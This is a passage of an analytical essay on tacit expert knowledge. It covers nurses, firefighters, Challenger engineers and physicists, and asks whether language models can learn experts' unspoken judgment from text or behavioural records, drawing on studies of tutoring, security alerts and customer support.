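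A related study shows what such cues look like when someone writes them down. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, looked at necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a baby's bowel, and that was fatal in 20% to 40% of cases. She interviewed 14 nurses whom their managers had named as experts and five with less experience. Each described a case in which she had rightly suspected the disease, and was then asked for one in which her hunch was wrong and one in which she had missed the signs. Textbooks mostly gave a list of symptoms without separating early ones from late ones, and concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses also watched the rest of the baby, and cared about which signs appeared together:

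| What the nurse sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and looks for more signs |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, or more pauses in breathing | Usually tells a doctor or senior nurse, so that feeding can stop |
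| Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen or no bowel sounds | Calls a doctor at once |

Much of what the nurses knew was relational tacit knowledge, which a model could pick up from this table. But one of the infection signs in Militello's full list is "look of the baby", from which a newcomer learns that the baby's look matters but not what to look for. Klein and colleagues thought that the feel of a spongy roof was also impossible to describe, and that people learn it by walking on roofs that are spongy and roofs that are not.

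Militello was also surprised to find few differences between expert and newer nurses. She suggested that two years of work might be enough to learn the strategies, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach them. But with only five newer nurses, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also didn't test whether nurses who use the table catch the disease sooner.

Experts leave out a lot even when they are trying to teach. Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three expert surgeons at the University of Southern California teaching an emergency procedure for opening the windpipe through the neck, and compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from detailed interviews. On average the surgeons omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They described 44% of all steps unprompted and 66% when interviewers questioned them. Three surgeons and one short procedure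 can't give a general rate, but these surgeons were deliberately teaching a routine skill, and a third of the steps were still missing after skilled questioning. A runbook that an engineer writes at the end of a long shift is probably no more complete.

Interviewers have used the critical decision method to study work much closer to the engineer's. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes a study of programmers who are expert at debugging complex computer systems. But Klein and colleagues needed two hours to interview each officer and another three to seven to code each incident. The time this takes is one reason to ask whether models could find the cues in records of what experts did.

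### When is intuition worth trusting?

Intuition served the nurses and firefighters well, but they may not be representative. Daniel Kahneman came to the subject after seeing his own intuition fail. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he continued to feel certain about them even after learning this.

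When he and Klein set out to write about their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. Their view is that a person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment contains reliable cues. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a baby gives some sign before it is obviously ill. A share price is different, because if public information could predict it, traders would already have acted on the information.
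- The person has had enough practice and feedback to learn the cues. Chess masters need something like 10,000 hours. A child needs far fewer examples to tell dogs from cats.

The cues don't have to guarantee the right answer. Good poker players lose many hands, but their results improve as they learn to spot favourable bets. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail the first condition altogether. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than newspaper readers' forecasts.

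People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician had a reputation for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People can't tell from the feeling of knowing whether it came from long practice or a rough guess, and they tend to feel surest when the evidence fits together neatly, even if it is flimsy. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it. This has to be done task by task, because most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, seem to be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse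 at spotting fraud.

Experts are inconsistent as well. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' judgments, made from personality tests, of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The formulas contained only knowledge the clinicians already had, but applied it the same way every time.

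### The engineer and the researcher

The on-call engineer meets both conditions fairly well. Computer systems constantly produce measurements, and a database fault usually shows up in some of them. An engineer on a busy service may handle dozens of incidents a year, and often learns within minutes whether an action worked. This is close to the fire officer's situation, and probably better in one respect, because the engineer can still study the measurements the next day.

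Experience does not always teach engineers to recognise danger. They keep changing the system, so a pattern that was once reliable may mean nothing a few months later. The worst outages are rare and tend to be new. Engineers can also fall into a mild form of the physician's trap. If they restart a database just as an unrelated network fault clears, they may credit the restart for the recovery and do the same next time. A careful postmortem, a written account of the incident and its causes, can correct the mistake, but only if someone checks whether the restart caused the recovery.

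A researcher deciding whether a new model is safe to release is in a much weaker position. The first condition may not hold. Test results may contain patterns that reliably distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, but nobody has a long record of models, test results and eventual harm from which to learn them. Cues may also go out of date as quickly as the tests.

The second condition fails more plainly. A company makes a handful of major releases a year, far fewer than the fires a fire officer attends in a career. If it releases a model and nothing terrible happens, its judgment may have been sound or it may have been lucky. If it holds the model back, it never finds out what would have happened. Personnel selectors and college admissions officers have a similar problem, since they don't see how the people they reject would have done. Kahneman and Klein list both among the professions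 whose experienced members perform poorly, drawing on a review by James Shanteau.

Some of the researcher's work is more like the engineer's. Someone who runs many experiments soon learns which results tend to vanish on a second run and what a broken test looks like. This skill may well be real, and it helps with the larger question. The danger is that the researcher and everyone else in the meeting will place the same trust in the researcher's overall safety assessment, a task the researcher has had little chance to learn. Long experience with language models doesn't show that someone can make that assessment well. Kahneman interviewed candidates for years without becoming good at picking officers.

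Matching an experienced human is therefore a demanding standard for a model handling outages, but possibly a low one for a model judging alignment evidence. A model that learned to agree with experienced researchers would learn their blind spots as well as whatever they get right.

### A warning without numbers

People with a well-founded intuition still have to persuade others. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning. They worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas had got past the first O-ring in a joint and left soot behind that ring.

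NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so temperature might have nothing to do with it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the boosters after the cold flight, thought the two cases were different. The cold launch had left a lot of jet black soot, while the soot from the warm one was grey. To him this meant that the seal on the cold launch had come much closer to failing. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He later testified that he had said only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

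The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers followed the rules, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. In NASA's engineering culture, a technical argument had to rest on numbers, and the colour of soot or an engineer's sense that something was wrong counted for little. The engineers had been trained to the same standard, and Boisjoly agreed that he didn't have the data.

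By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, NASA had some reason to hesitate before trusting Boisjoly's judgment. He knew the joints well, but he had seen the effects of only one launch at 53°F and none at anything colder, so nobody could have developed a feel for how the seals behaved near freezing. But that lack of experience was also a reason not to launch. Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, told the official inquiry that his team had found itself trying to prove that evening that the rocket would fail, and had been unable to do so.

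## Why do some sociologists say language models lack expert judgment?

Firefighters and nurses learn largely from the cases they handle. Scientists also have to learn from one another, because nobody can repeat every experiment and they need to know whose results to believe. Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that language models lack this kind of judgment because they learn from what scientists write and miss what scientists say to each other. The philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted their article in February 2026.

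### From talk to print

Their argument has four steps:

- A new scientific idea starts with almost nothing written about it, and most new ideas are useless.
- Small, closed groups of specialists work out which ideas deserve attention, mainly by talking. Newcomers learn to make these judgments by joining in.
- The ideas that survive spread into print, and by then the specialists mostly agree about them.
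- Models learn from print. They can therefore repeat a settled consensus, but they have little to go on while specialists are still forming one.

Collins and Thorne expect models to do well on settled questions. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered no. Most traced the idea to Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper. By August 2015 that paper had 2,142 citations on Google Scholar, according to Collins and colleagues, so anyone who judged it by citations alone would have thought it important. The models seem to have also learned from what people wrote about the paper, though Collins and Thorne also consider it possible that developers corrected the models by hand.

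The argument's last step is too simple, because the models of 2026 learn from more than print. But even the recordings that OpenAI uses are unlikely to include the private conversations in which physicists decide what to ignore, so this correction doesn't refute the argument.

### Why physicists ignored a paper

The main example comes from *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014). Collins sent a few gravitational wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper argued that detectors like LIGO, which send laser light through tubes with the air pumped out, could not detect gravitational waves. One physicist called it "professionally done" and praised its text and figures. The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and did not follow it up.

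Collins listed eight reasons. The physicists gave seven of them, and he added the one about training himself. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgments as tacit, but a model could recover most of them from text:

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could a model get this from text? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Partly, because what physicists read affects what they cite |
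| Something about the style was off | Probably, since even simple software can detect odd style |
| They had never heard of the journal | Yes, from how rarely other papers mention it |
| They had never heard of the author | Yes, in the same way |
| They had never come across this article or similar ones by the author | Roughly, from the lack of any discussion |
| The author had achieved little in science | Mostly, from the publication record |
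| The journal's authors mainly cited one another | Yes, by counting, though someone has to decide how much is too much |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, long after physicists had lost interest in such attacks | Yes, because people have written a lot about them |

Some direct evidence supports this. Collins and colleagues report that arXiv's automatic filters would have flagged the paper. A current model can also follow the paper's argument and may know the history of attacks on relativity.

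Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" the physicists' criteria by reading, but they object that a statistical measure of what is normal would also rule out every radical new idea. Experts make exceptions for some of these ideas. One of the physicists mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein", and physicists in the field did consider Joseph Weber's claim that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. Similarly, *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study of arXiv, reports that the site's human moderators said they would accept papers by familiar authors whose conclusions they doubted, as long as the authors were engaged in the field's debates. This is a good objection to a crude filter, but it is weaker against a model that can read the argument and look up who made it.

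The fringe paper was also an easy case. Collins and colleagues found harder cases among papers that had passed arXiv's filters, besides the Weber paper that no one had read. A 1989 paper reported that detectors in Rome and Maryland had picked up signals at about the time of a supernova two years earlier. Specialists no longer trusted either group, but the paper had 67 citations by 2015. A careful model might still have flagged the paper as suspicious because, by the paper's own account, the signals implied that 2,400 times the sun's mass had been completely converted into energy.

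A model would probably have had more trouble judging a 2015 paper on the Casimir effect, a tiny force between surfaces that are very close together. In it, a respected theorist returned to a dispute that younger physicists had dropped without settling. An expert said that people in the field would think "oh no, not this again!", but also that such papers were technically correct. A reader could not discover this opinion by checking the paper for mistakes, because it may contain none. One group of physicists, however, still thought highly of the work.

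### Testing models on physics

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.1 with 11 questions about gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Two physicists marked the answers, which scored between 6 and 10 out of 10. The team then made custom versions by uploading ten papers on each subject from viXra, a website for work outside the scientific mainstream, and telling the model to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject. No answer from these versions scored more than 2, though the answers were as fluent as before.

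This shows how easily someone could build a misleading adviser. It is weak evidence about whether a model can recognise fringe science, because the model was instructed to believe the papers. The unmodified model gave mostly sound answers, but the questions were about well-established physics, where Collins and Thorne would expect it to do well.

The models did worse on another of the team's tests. Collins asked a panel of them to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, in which a neutron star of 10 solar masses was spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the responses mentioned this. None mentioned that LIGO could not detect such a heavy system, because the frequency of its waves would be too low.

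No physicists took this test for comparison, and the prompt asked for a paper, not a check of the claim. Still, an expert adviser should object to an impossible premise without being asked. The limit on a neutron star's mass is in textbooks, so lack of access to physicists' conversations can't explain why the models missed the error. They were more like Ryle's weak chess player, who has been taught the principles of good play but doesn't apply them.

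### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested models with a variation of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle. A game show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. The contestant picks a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat. The contestant may then switch to the remaining box. Switching wins the car whenever the first choice was wrong, which happens two times in three.

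In 2023 Colin Fraser, a blogger, gave ChatGPT a variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching doors, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suspected that the correct answer came from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or from a correction by the developers, so they invented a new variant that nobody had discussed.

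In late April 2025, the researchers gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem that began, "After the apocalypse the few survivors agreed to play the Monty Hall game". The contestant chose box A, the host opened box C to show a goat, and the question was whether the contestant should change boxes. All 20 models advised switching to box B. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none pointed out that a survivor might prefer a goat.

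Collins and Thorne also asked people the question and used ten of the 14 replies. All ten said a goat might now be worth more than a car, often because it provides milk or meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has one two times in three. One person asked instead for box C, which guaranteed a goat because the one inside was already visible.

The difference is large, but some of it may come from the way Collins and Thorne ran the test:

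- They discarded four human replies. One was just "yes", which agreed with the models, and another said not to change but gave no reason. The other two disputed the solution to the original puzzle. If all four count as failures, 10 of 14 people saw the point, which is still far better than none of 20 models.
- Fourteen of the 20 models came from only four companies, so their answers were not independent.
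- The people had just had the original puzzle and its solution explained to them. The apocalypse was the obvious new element, and they had reason to wonder why it was there. The models got the question without this introduction.
- "Switch" is a defensible answer, because players of the Monty Hall game are normally trying to win the car. Two of the ten people said that switching made sense for anyone who still wanted it.

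The test measured whether the models could pick up a hint, which experts need to be able to do, and the models did badly. But one puzzle can't establish Collins and Thorne's conclusion that models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked", especially when newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

They have better evidence for what they call overshadowing, in which a much-discussed answer leads a model to overlook the details of the question. Their examples come from the writer Nikhil Anand. He told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. When he asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that held them both, it planned several trips, as in the old puzzle that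 also has a wolf and a cabbage.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight providers' models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one puzzle, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a special sheep, which the player wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the ordinary one. If the player has picked the special sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one, but if the player has picked the car, this happens only half the time. The player is therefore twice as likely to have the special sheep as the car and should stay, but several models advised switching.

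The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. They solved most of the famous paradoxes almost perfectly in their usual wording, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles. The true effect may be larger, because some of the stronger models recognised the puzzles anyway. An engineer faces a similar risk when a new fault looks like one in the runbook.

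### Do models improve only because people write more?

Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication, because people will have written about it or developers will have added the answer. In their view, models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer".

The prediction can't test that view. If models later solve the puzzle, Collins and Thorne can attribute that to the publicity, and if the models fail, that also fits the theory. A fair test would compare older and newer models on an unpublished puzzle.

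Collins himself has provided a small piece of evidence against the theory. Once ChatGPT could handle the glass doors, he tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. It is hard to believe that anyone had discussed this version online, but ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did this "remains a puzzle". They could argue that it had learned from Fraser's puzzle the general lesson that visible clues matter, but applying a lesson to a new case is a large part of what people mean by understanding.

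The results of Avena and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the theory. On the counterintuitive puzzles, models did better with step-by-step reasoning than without it, except for Mistral Large 3. The versions of each model with and without this reasoning were available at the same time and had probably learned from much the same human writing, so the improvement seems to come from the way the models were trained to reason or from the extra work they did before answering.

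In their conclusion, Collins and Thorne make the more modest claim that some improvements depend mainly on what people have written, and they accept that better design, larger models and better training can all help. This claim is plausible, and overshadowing is a reason to believe it. The stronger claim is no longer tenable, because models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and there was no written proof for the models to absorb.

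Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, warns that outsiders often can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or repeated someone else's work, because they can't see its training data or the full record of its use. This is a serious problem for minor results, where the crucial step may be in an obscure paper, but less serious for a famous problem that many people have been trying to solve.

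Collins and Thorne allow that machines could make discoveries in what they call hypernormal sciences, where researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, and they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to research there. Mathematics only partly fits this description, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof but have no agreed procedure for finding one. Collins and Thorne also say that any field in which computers add to knowledge "must be close to" hypernormal. If they apply the label only after a machine has succeeded, no success could count as evidence against their view.

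They put "post-normal" sciences at the other extreme. These depend heavily on judgment, however long the experts talk. They give the example of deciding on a Covid lockdown, which involves education, the economy and how far people will comply. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to such sciences. The decision to release an AI model is closer to this extreme, so a language model's success at proofs is weak evidence that it could make that decision well.

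### Judgment without a childhood

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, traces the problem to learning that happens long before the research laboratory. Children learn to speak and acquire a moral sense at home, then learn to write at school, and some later learn a specialism among its practitioners. A model starts partway through the school stage and learns from the internet. Collins speculates that small children get the idea of truth because the people around them keep calling the same things by the same names. Research groups also depend on honesty, because members have to trust one another's reports.

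On this view, a good upbringing exposes the learner to only a few trustworthy voices. Collins imagines a baby who can read at birth and learns only from the internet. He thinks this baby would form no stable picture of the world, even though it is conscious. He describes developers' use of human ratings as an attempt to supply the missing upbringing afterwards, and worries about who decides what that upbringing should contain.

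The account of childhood is speculative, as Collins says. How a model acquired a habit also doesn't determine whether the habit is reliable. A model could learn from ratings to distinguish strong evidence from weak, or only to sound as if it can, and researchers would have to test its behaviour to find out which.

Collins tested ChatGPT by asking it who he was. It attributed six books to him, but one didn't seem to exist and two were altered titles of other people's books. A referee called the paper outdated because a newer version of ChatGPT no longer made these mistakes. Collins replied that the developers might have fixed this example without fixing the tendency to make such mistakes. He also argued that outside critics should say what AI will "never" do without some particular change, because everyone learns something when the critics turn out to be wrong. This policy is reasonable if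 the critics then revise their theory.

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Robert Evans published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models. Three involve a model's inability to assess its own knowledge, four involve its interactions with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The researchers trace all 13 to the sources from which models learn. They give an example of each kind, which shows that the failure happens but not how often, or whether it still happens in newer models.

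Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes a "response imperative" in models, a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. Of the ideas in the classification, this one matters most for safety. People, by contrast, acquire a "classroom sensibility", which includes knowing when the evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Anthropic needed similar judgment when it called its influence test inconclusive. The fact that models did not go to school does not settle whether they can learn this judgment.

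### What a model would still have to learn

The results of 2026 count against the claim that models can't deal with anything new, but less strongly against the claim that they are poor at knowing what to ignore. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each counterintuitive puzzle, presented as the user's opinion. A wrong answer alone lowered the models' scores by 11% on average, and one with a faulty argument written by the researchers lowered them by 7%. When the argument came from another model's mistaken solution, scores fell by 34%. Every model did worse, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly protect them. Like the fringe paper, these arguments were fluent and looked competent but were wrong. The physicists could dismiss that paper without working through it.

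Collins and Thorne concede that a model might learn such judgment from experts. If it could follow speech well enough, it could join a community such as gravitational wave physicists and might pick up understanding from their conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, which Collins also lacked. They also warn against letting models learn continually from all kinds of speech, because scientists keep their discussions reliable by controlling who takes part.

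This concession makes their argument mainly about access. They also count emails and text messages as conversation when the writers know each other from meeting in person. Much of the "spoken" knowledge they describe is therefore already text, and models lack it because it is private. A research group could give its own messages to a model. That might not be enough, since Collins often couldn't tell how seriously to take an email when he didn't know its writer. But he could at least see how physicists who knew the writer replied.

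## Can a model learn from records what experts cannot put into words?

Behavioural records show what experts did rather than how they explained it. They include a research group's messages, chat logs, code reviews and incident channels. Experts may follow a rule they can't state, so anyone with enough of their decisions, and the situations that prompted them, can look for the pattern.

A developer can train a language model on such records to predict what the expert did in each case. If the expert's decisions depend on some cue, the model predicts better by responding to that cue, even if nobody has named it. Or someone can show the records to a model that is already trained and ask it to write down the pattern. Knowledge gained through training is stored in the weights, where it is hard to inspect, while people can read a written summary, correct it and give it to a trainee. Lewis Goldberg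 did something similar when he fitted formulas to clinicians' judgments, but his formulas could use only the test scores he gave them, whereas a language model can read a whole incident channel.

### A cue the engineer never mentions

Suppose an engineer has handled 200 alerts about failed card payments and woken a colleague for some of them. The engineer says they wake a colleague when more than 5% of payments are failing. The log also records whether the failures involved cards from one bank or several. The numbers are invented.

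| Failure rate | Cards affected | Alerts | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Several banks | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| Above 5% | One bank | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| 5% or below | Several banks | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| 5% or below | One bank | 70 | 7 (10%) |

The engineer's stated rule correctly predicts 119 of the 200 decisions, while the rule "escalate if several banks are affected" predicts 173. The number of banks makes a large difference at both failure rates, so it isn't just a stand-in for the failure rate. This makes sense, because when only one bank's cards fail, the fault is probably the bank's, but when several fail together, it is probably in the company's own system. The engineer may never have thought of it this way. A model trained on the log would still learn to rely heavily on the number of banks, and a model asked to summarise the log might include this pattern in its summary.

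A model can learn an expert's unspoken cue from records only if the cue varies separately from other features of the situation. If failures at several banks nearly always followed a software update, the log could not show whether the engineer was responding to several banks being affected or to the update, and a model might learn the wrong one. Budding describes an image classifier with this fault. It recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training data. The test pictures had the same watermark, so the classifier did well on the test and nobody noticed.

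The model also learns any mistakes the engineer makes. If some of the 81 escalations were pointless, a model trained only on the decisions will learn to escalate similar cases. Correcting this requires a record of outcomes, such as whether the colleague was needed.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tried a similar approach on real security alerts. Analysts at a large company either dismiss an alert as harmless or escalate it as a possible attack. For each of four types of alert, a model read 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and wrote a guidance document. Over many rounds, it then sorted the alerts using the document, examined its mistakes and revised the document. The researchers accepted only versions that led the model to escalate every alert the analysts had escalated, because missing an intrusion is much worse than checking a false alarm. For alerts about stolen login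 credentials, accuracy on the past alerts rose from 22% to 91%.

The researchers then tested the guidance on 150 later alerts of each type. For three of the four types, it caught every alert that the analysts had escalated. For the fourth, it caught 81%, while rival methods caught 49% to 58%. Two of the later sets contained only 19 and 5 escalated alerts, so a perfect score on either would be weak evidence. The researchers treated the analysts' decisions as correct, so the scores measure agreement with analysts, not how many attacks the guidance would stop.

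### Guidance from experts and guidance from their records

Agreement with experts doesn't show that the experts couldn't have written the guidance themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared guidance written by a model with guidance from experts. They used real maths tutoring conversations with young schoolchildren that each ended with the child making a mistake. For every mistake, they had a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

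Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, the most it could take in at once, and asked it to extract the thinking of expert teachers. GPT-4o wrote eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. The researchers also had it write two other versions of the guidance, one without seeing any conversations and one based on the conversations but with exactly three steps.

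They then recruited people with no experience of maths tutoring and randomly assigned them to five groups, each with different guidance or none. After they excluded people who had not followed instructions or paid attention, 456 remained. Each participant studied three example conversations and then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average of the two scores minus the novice's, for the same mistake.

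| Guidance | Novices | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| Experts' own framework | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in any form | 91 | −0.088 |

The gap was 0.517 points smaller with the free-form guidance from conversations than with the experts' framework. Novices who used the free-form guidance scored about the same as the experts.

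Replies written with the free-form guidance scored 0.818 points higher on caring than those written with the experts' framework, but the difference on usefulness was small enough to be chance. The second step of the free-form guidance was to start the reply by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' framework listed encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies, with no instruction on when to use it.

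Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. The support is weak, because almost any teacher could say it helps to praise a child's attempt. The experts' framework was a classification scheme, while GPT-4o produced a list of instructions, which is easier for a beginner to follow. The novices may have benefited more from clearer writing than from knowledge the experts could not express.

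Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the conversations contained useful knowledge. This time GPT-4o wrote the replies, using each kind of guidance. Results were unstable when the guidance came from one to three conversations, and scores settled at a higher level once it drew on enough of them. Replies using guidance from all 320 conversations scored 0.246 points higher than those using the experts' framework. Overall, they scored no higher than replies using general tips from two university teaching pages, but they scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness. Some of this advantage may have come from GPT-4o's existing knowledge of teaching maths.

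All these scores depend on a model's ratings of the replies. As a check, eight people with tutoring experience marked replies from a set of 40. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The scores are therefore less reliable for usefulness, which matters more. Nobody measured whether a child learned anything from the replies.

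The method also needs a capable model. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produced guidance that didn't improve its replies, while two Claude models from 2025 largely reproduced the GPT-4o results.

### Spreading the habits of the best workers

The best-known workplace study of this kind used records of outcomes as well as behaviour. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Of these, 1,636 got an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past chats labelled with results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, and agents could ignore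 both.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly over the autumn and winter of 2020–21. This let the researchers compare how agents' output changed after they got the assistant with how it changed over the same months for agents who didn't have it. Managers chose who got it first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small pilot that assigned agents at random gave similar results.

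On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

This is the pattern to expect if the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits, because the best agents already had them. But weaker workers have more room to improve whatever a tool teaches them, so the pattern alone proves little. Two other findings are more informative:

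- Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, the two groups' messages went from 0.55 to 0.61. The rise is larger than it looks, since a strong agent's own messages before and after getting the assistant scored only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive", because changes in what customers asked about could also affect the wording.
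- Some of the benefit remained when the assistant stopped working. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true of those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not of those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough.

The agents therefore seem to have learned something, and some of it may have been tacit. For example, top performers ask more questions before they offer a solution, and the assistant picked this up without anyone having to write it down. But the assistant also found documents, supplied friendly phrases and improved agents' English. The study can't separate the benefits of this help from those of knowledge the best agents couldn't explain.

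A newer experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a reason for caution about what such gains mean. It randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents benefited most, as in the earlier study, but the best agents' ratings fell and more of their customers came back. This was apparently because the assistant disrupted the way the best agents handled several chats at once.

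In both the Alibaba and the tutoring experiments, people communicated better but did not clearly get better at solving the problem. Better communication alone is still useful in customer service, but it could do harm in safety work, because a mistaken diagnosis is more dangerous when it sounds like an expert's.

### Does the model know the rule, or only act as if it did?

A model that predicts the engineer's escalations might have learned the rule about banks, or it might have memorised the 200 alerts one at a time. Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which Budding applies to language models, distinguishes these cases. He sets three conditions:

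- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. An alert and a decision to escalate both do.
- Causal systematicity: cases that follow the same pattern must have a common cause inside the system. For example, a single component might respond to failures at several banks and influence the decision in all 70 of those alerts. A system that had memorised each alert separately would fail this condition even if it gave the same answers.
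- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that brings the common component into play. Inside a neural network, this might be a pattern of activity that every alert about several banks produces.

Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the third condition if they use distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs need not share an identical property. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough. A language model turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Words with related meanings get similar lists, which lets the model process them in similar ways.

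The main evidence for the second condition is the experiment that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edit changed the model's answers to reworded questions about the tower and mostly left unrelated facts alone, though neither result was perfect. If the model had memorised separate sentences, the edit would have changed only one answer. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the original method may not have found where the model stored the fact. Budding also relies on editing experiments to argue that similar inputs follow the same path, so the weakened third condition has little independent support. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from GPT-J, an early model.

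A model that met all three of Davies's conditions might still lack collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. The conditions describe the inner workings of one system, but a group decides what counts as getting something right and can later change that standard. For example, a model could meet all three conditions for a rule that the team abandoned last year.

Chen and colleagues had to deal with this problem. Analysts might escalate any contact with a suspicious internet address until the company blocks it, and then start dismissing the same alerts. The researchers therefore designed their system to rebuild its guidance from recent decisions instead of adding to the old examples. A model updated this way can follow the group's standards only while people keep making and recording decisions. Someone who works in the group hears why the standard changed and may have argued for the change.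 Collins would say that a model needs to take part like this. Budding's argument doesn't settle whether Collins is right, because it concerns what a model has learned and not how it keeps up with a community.

### What records leave out

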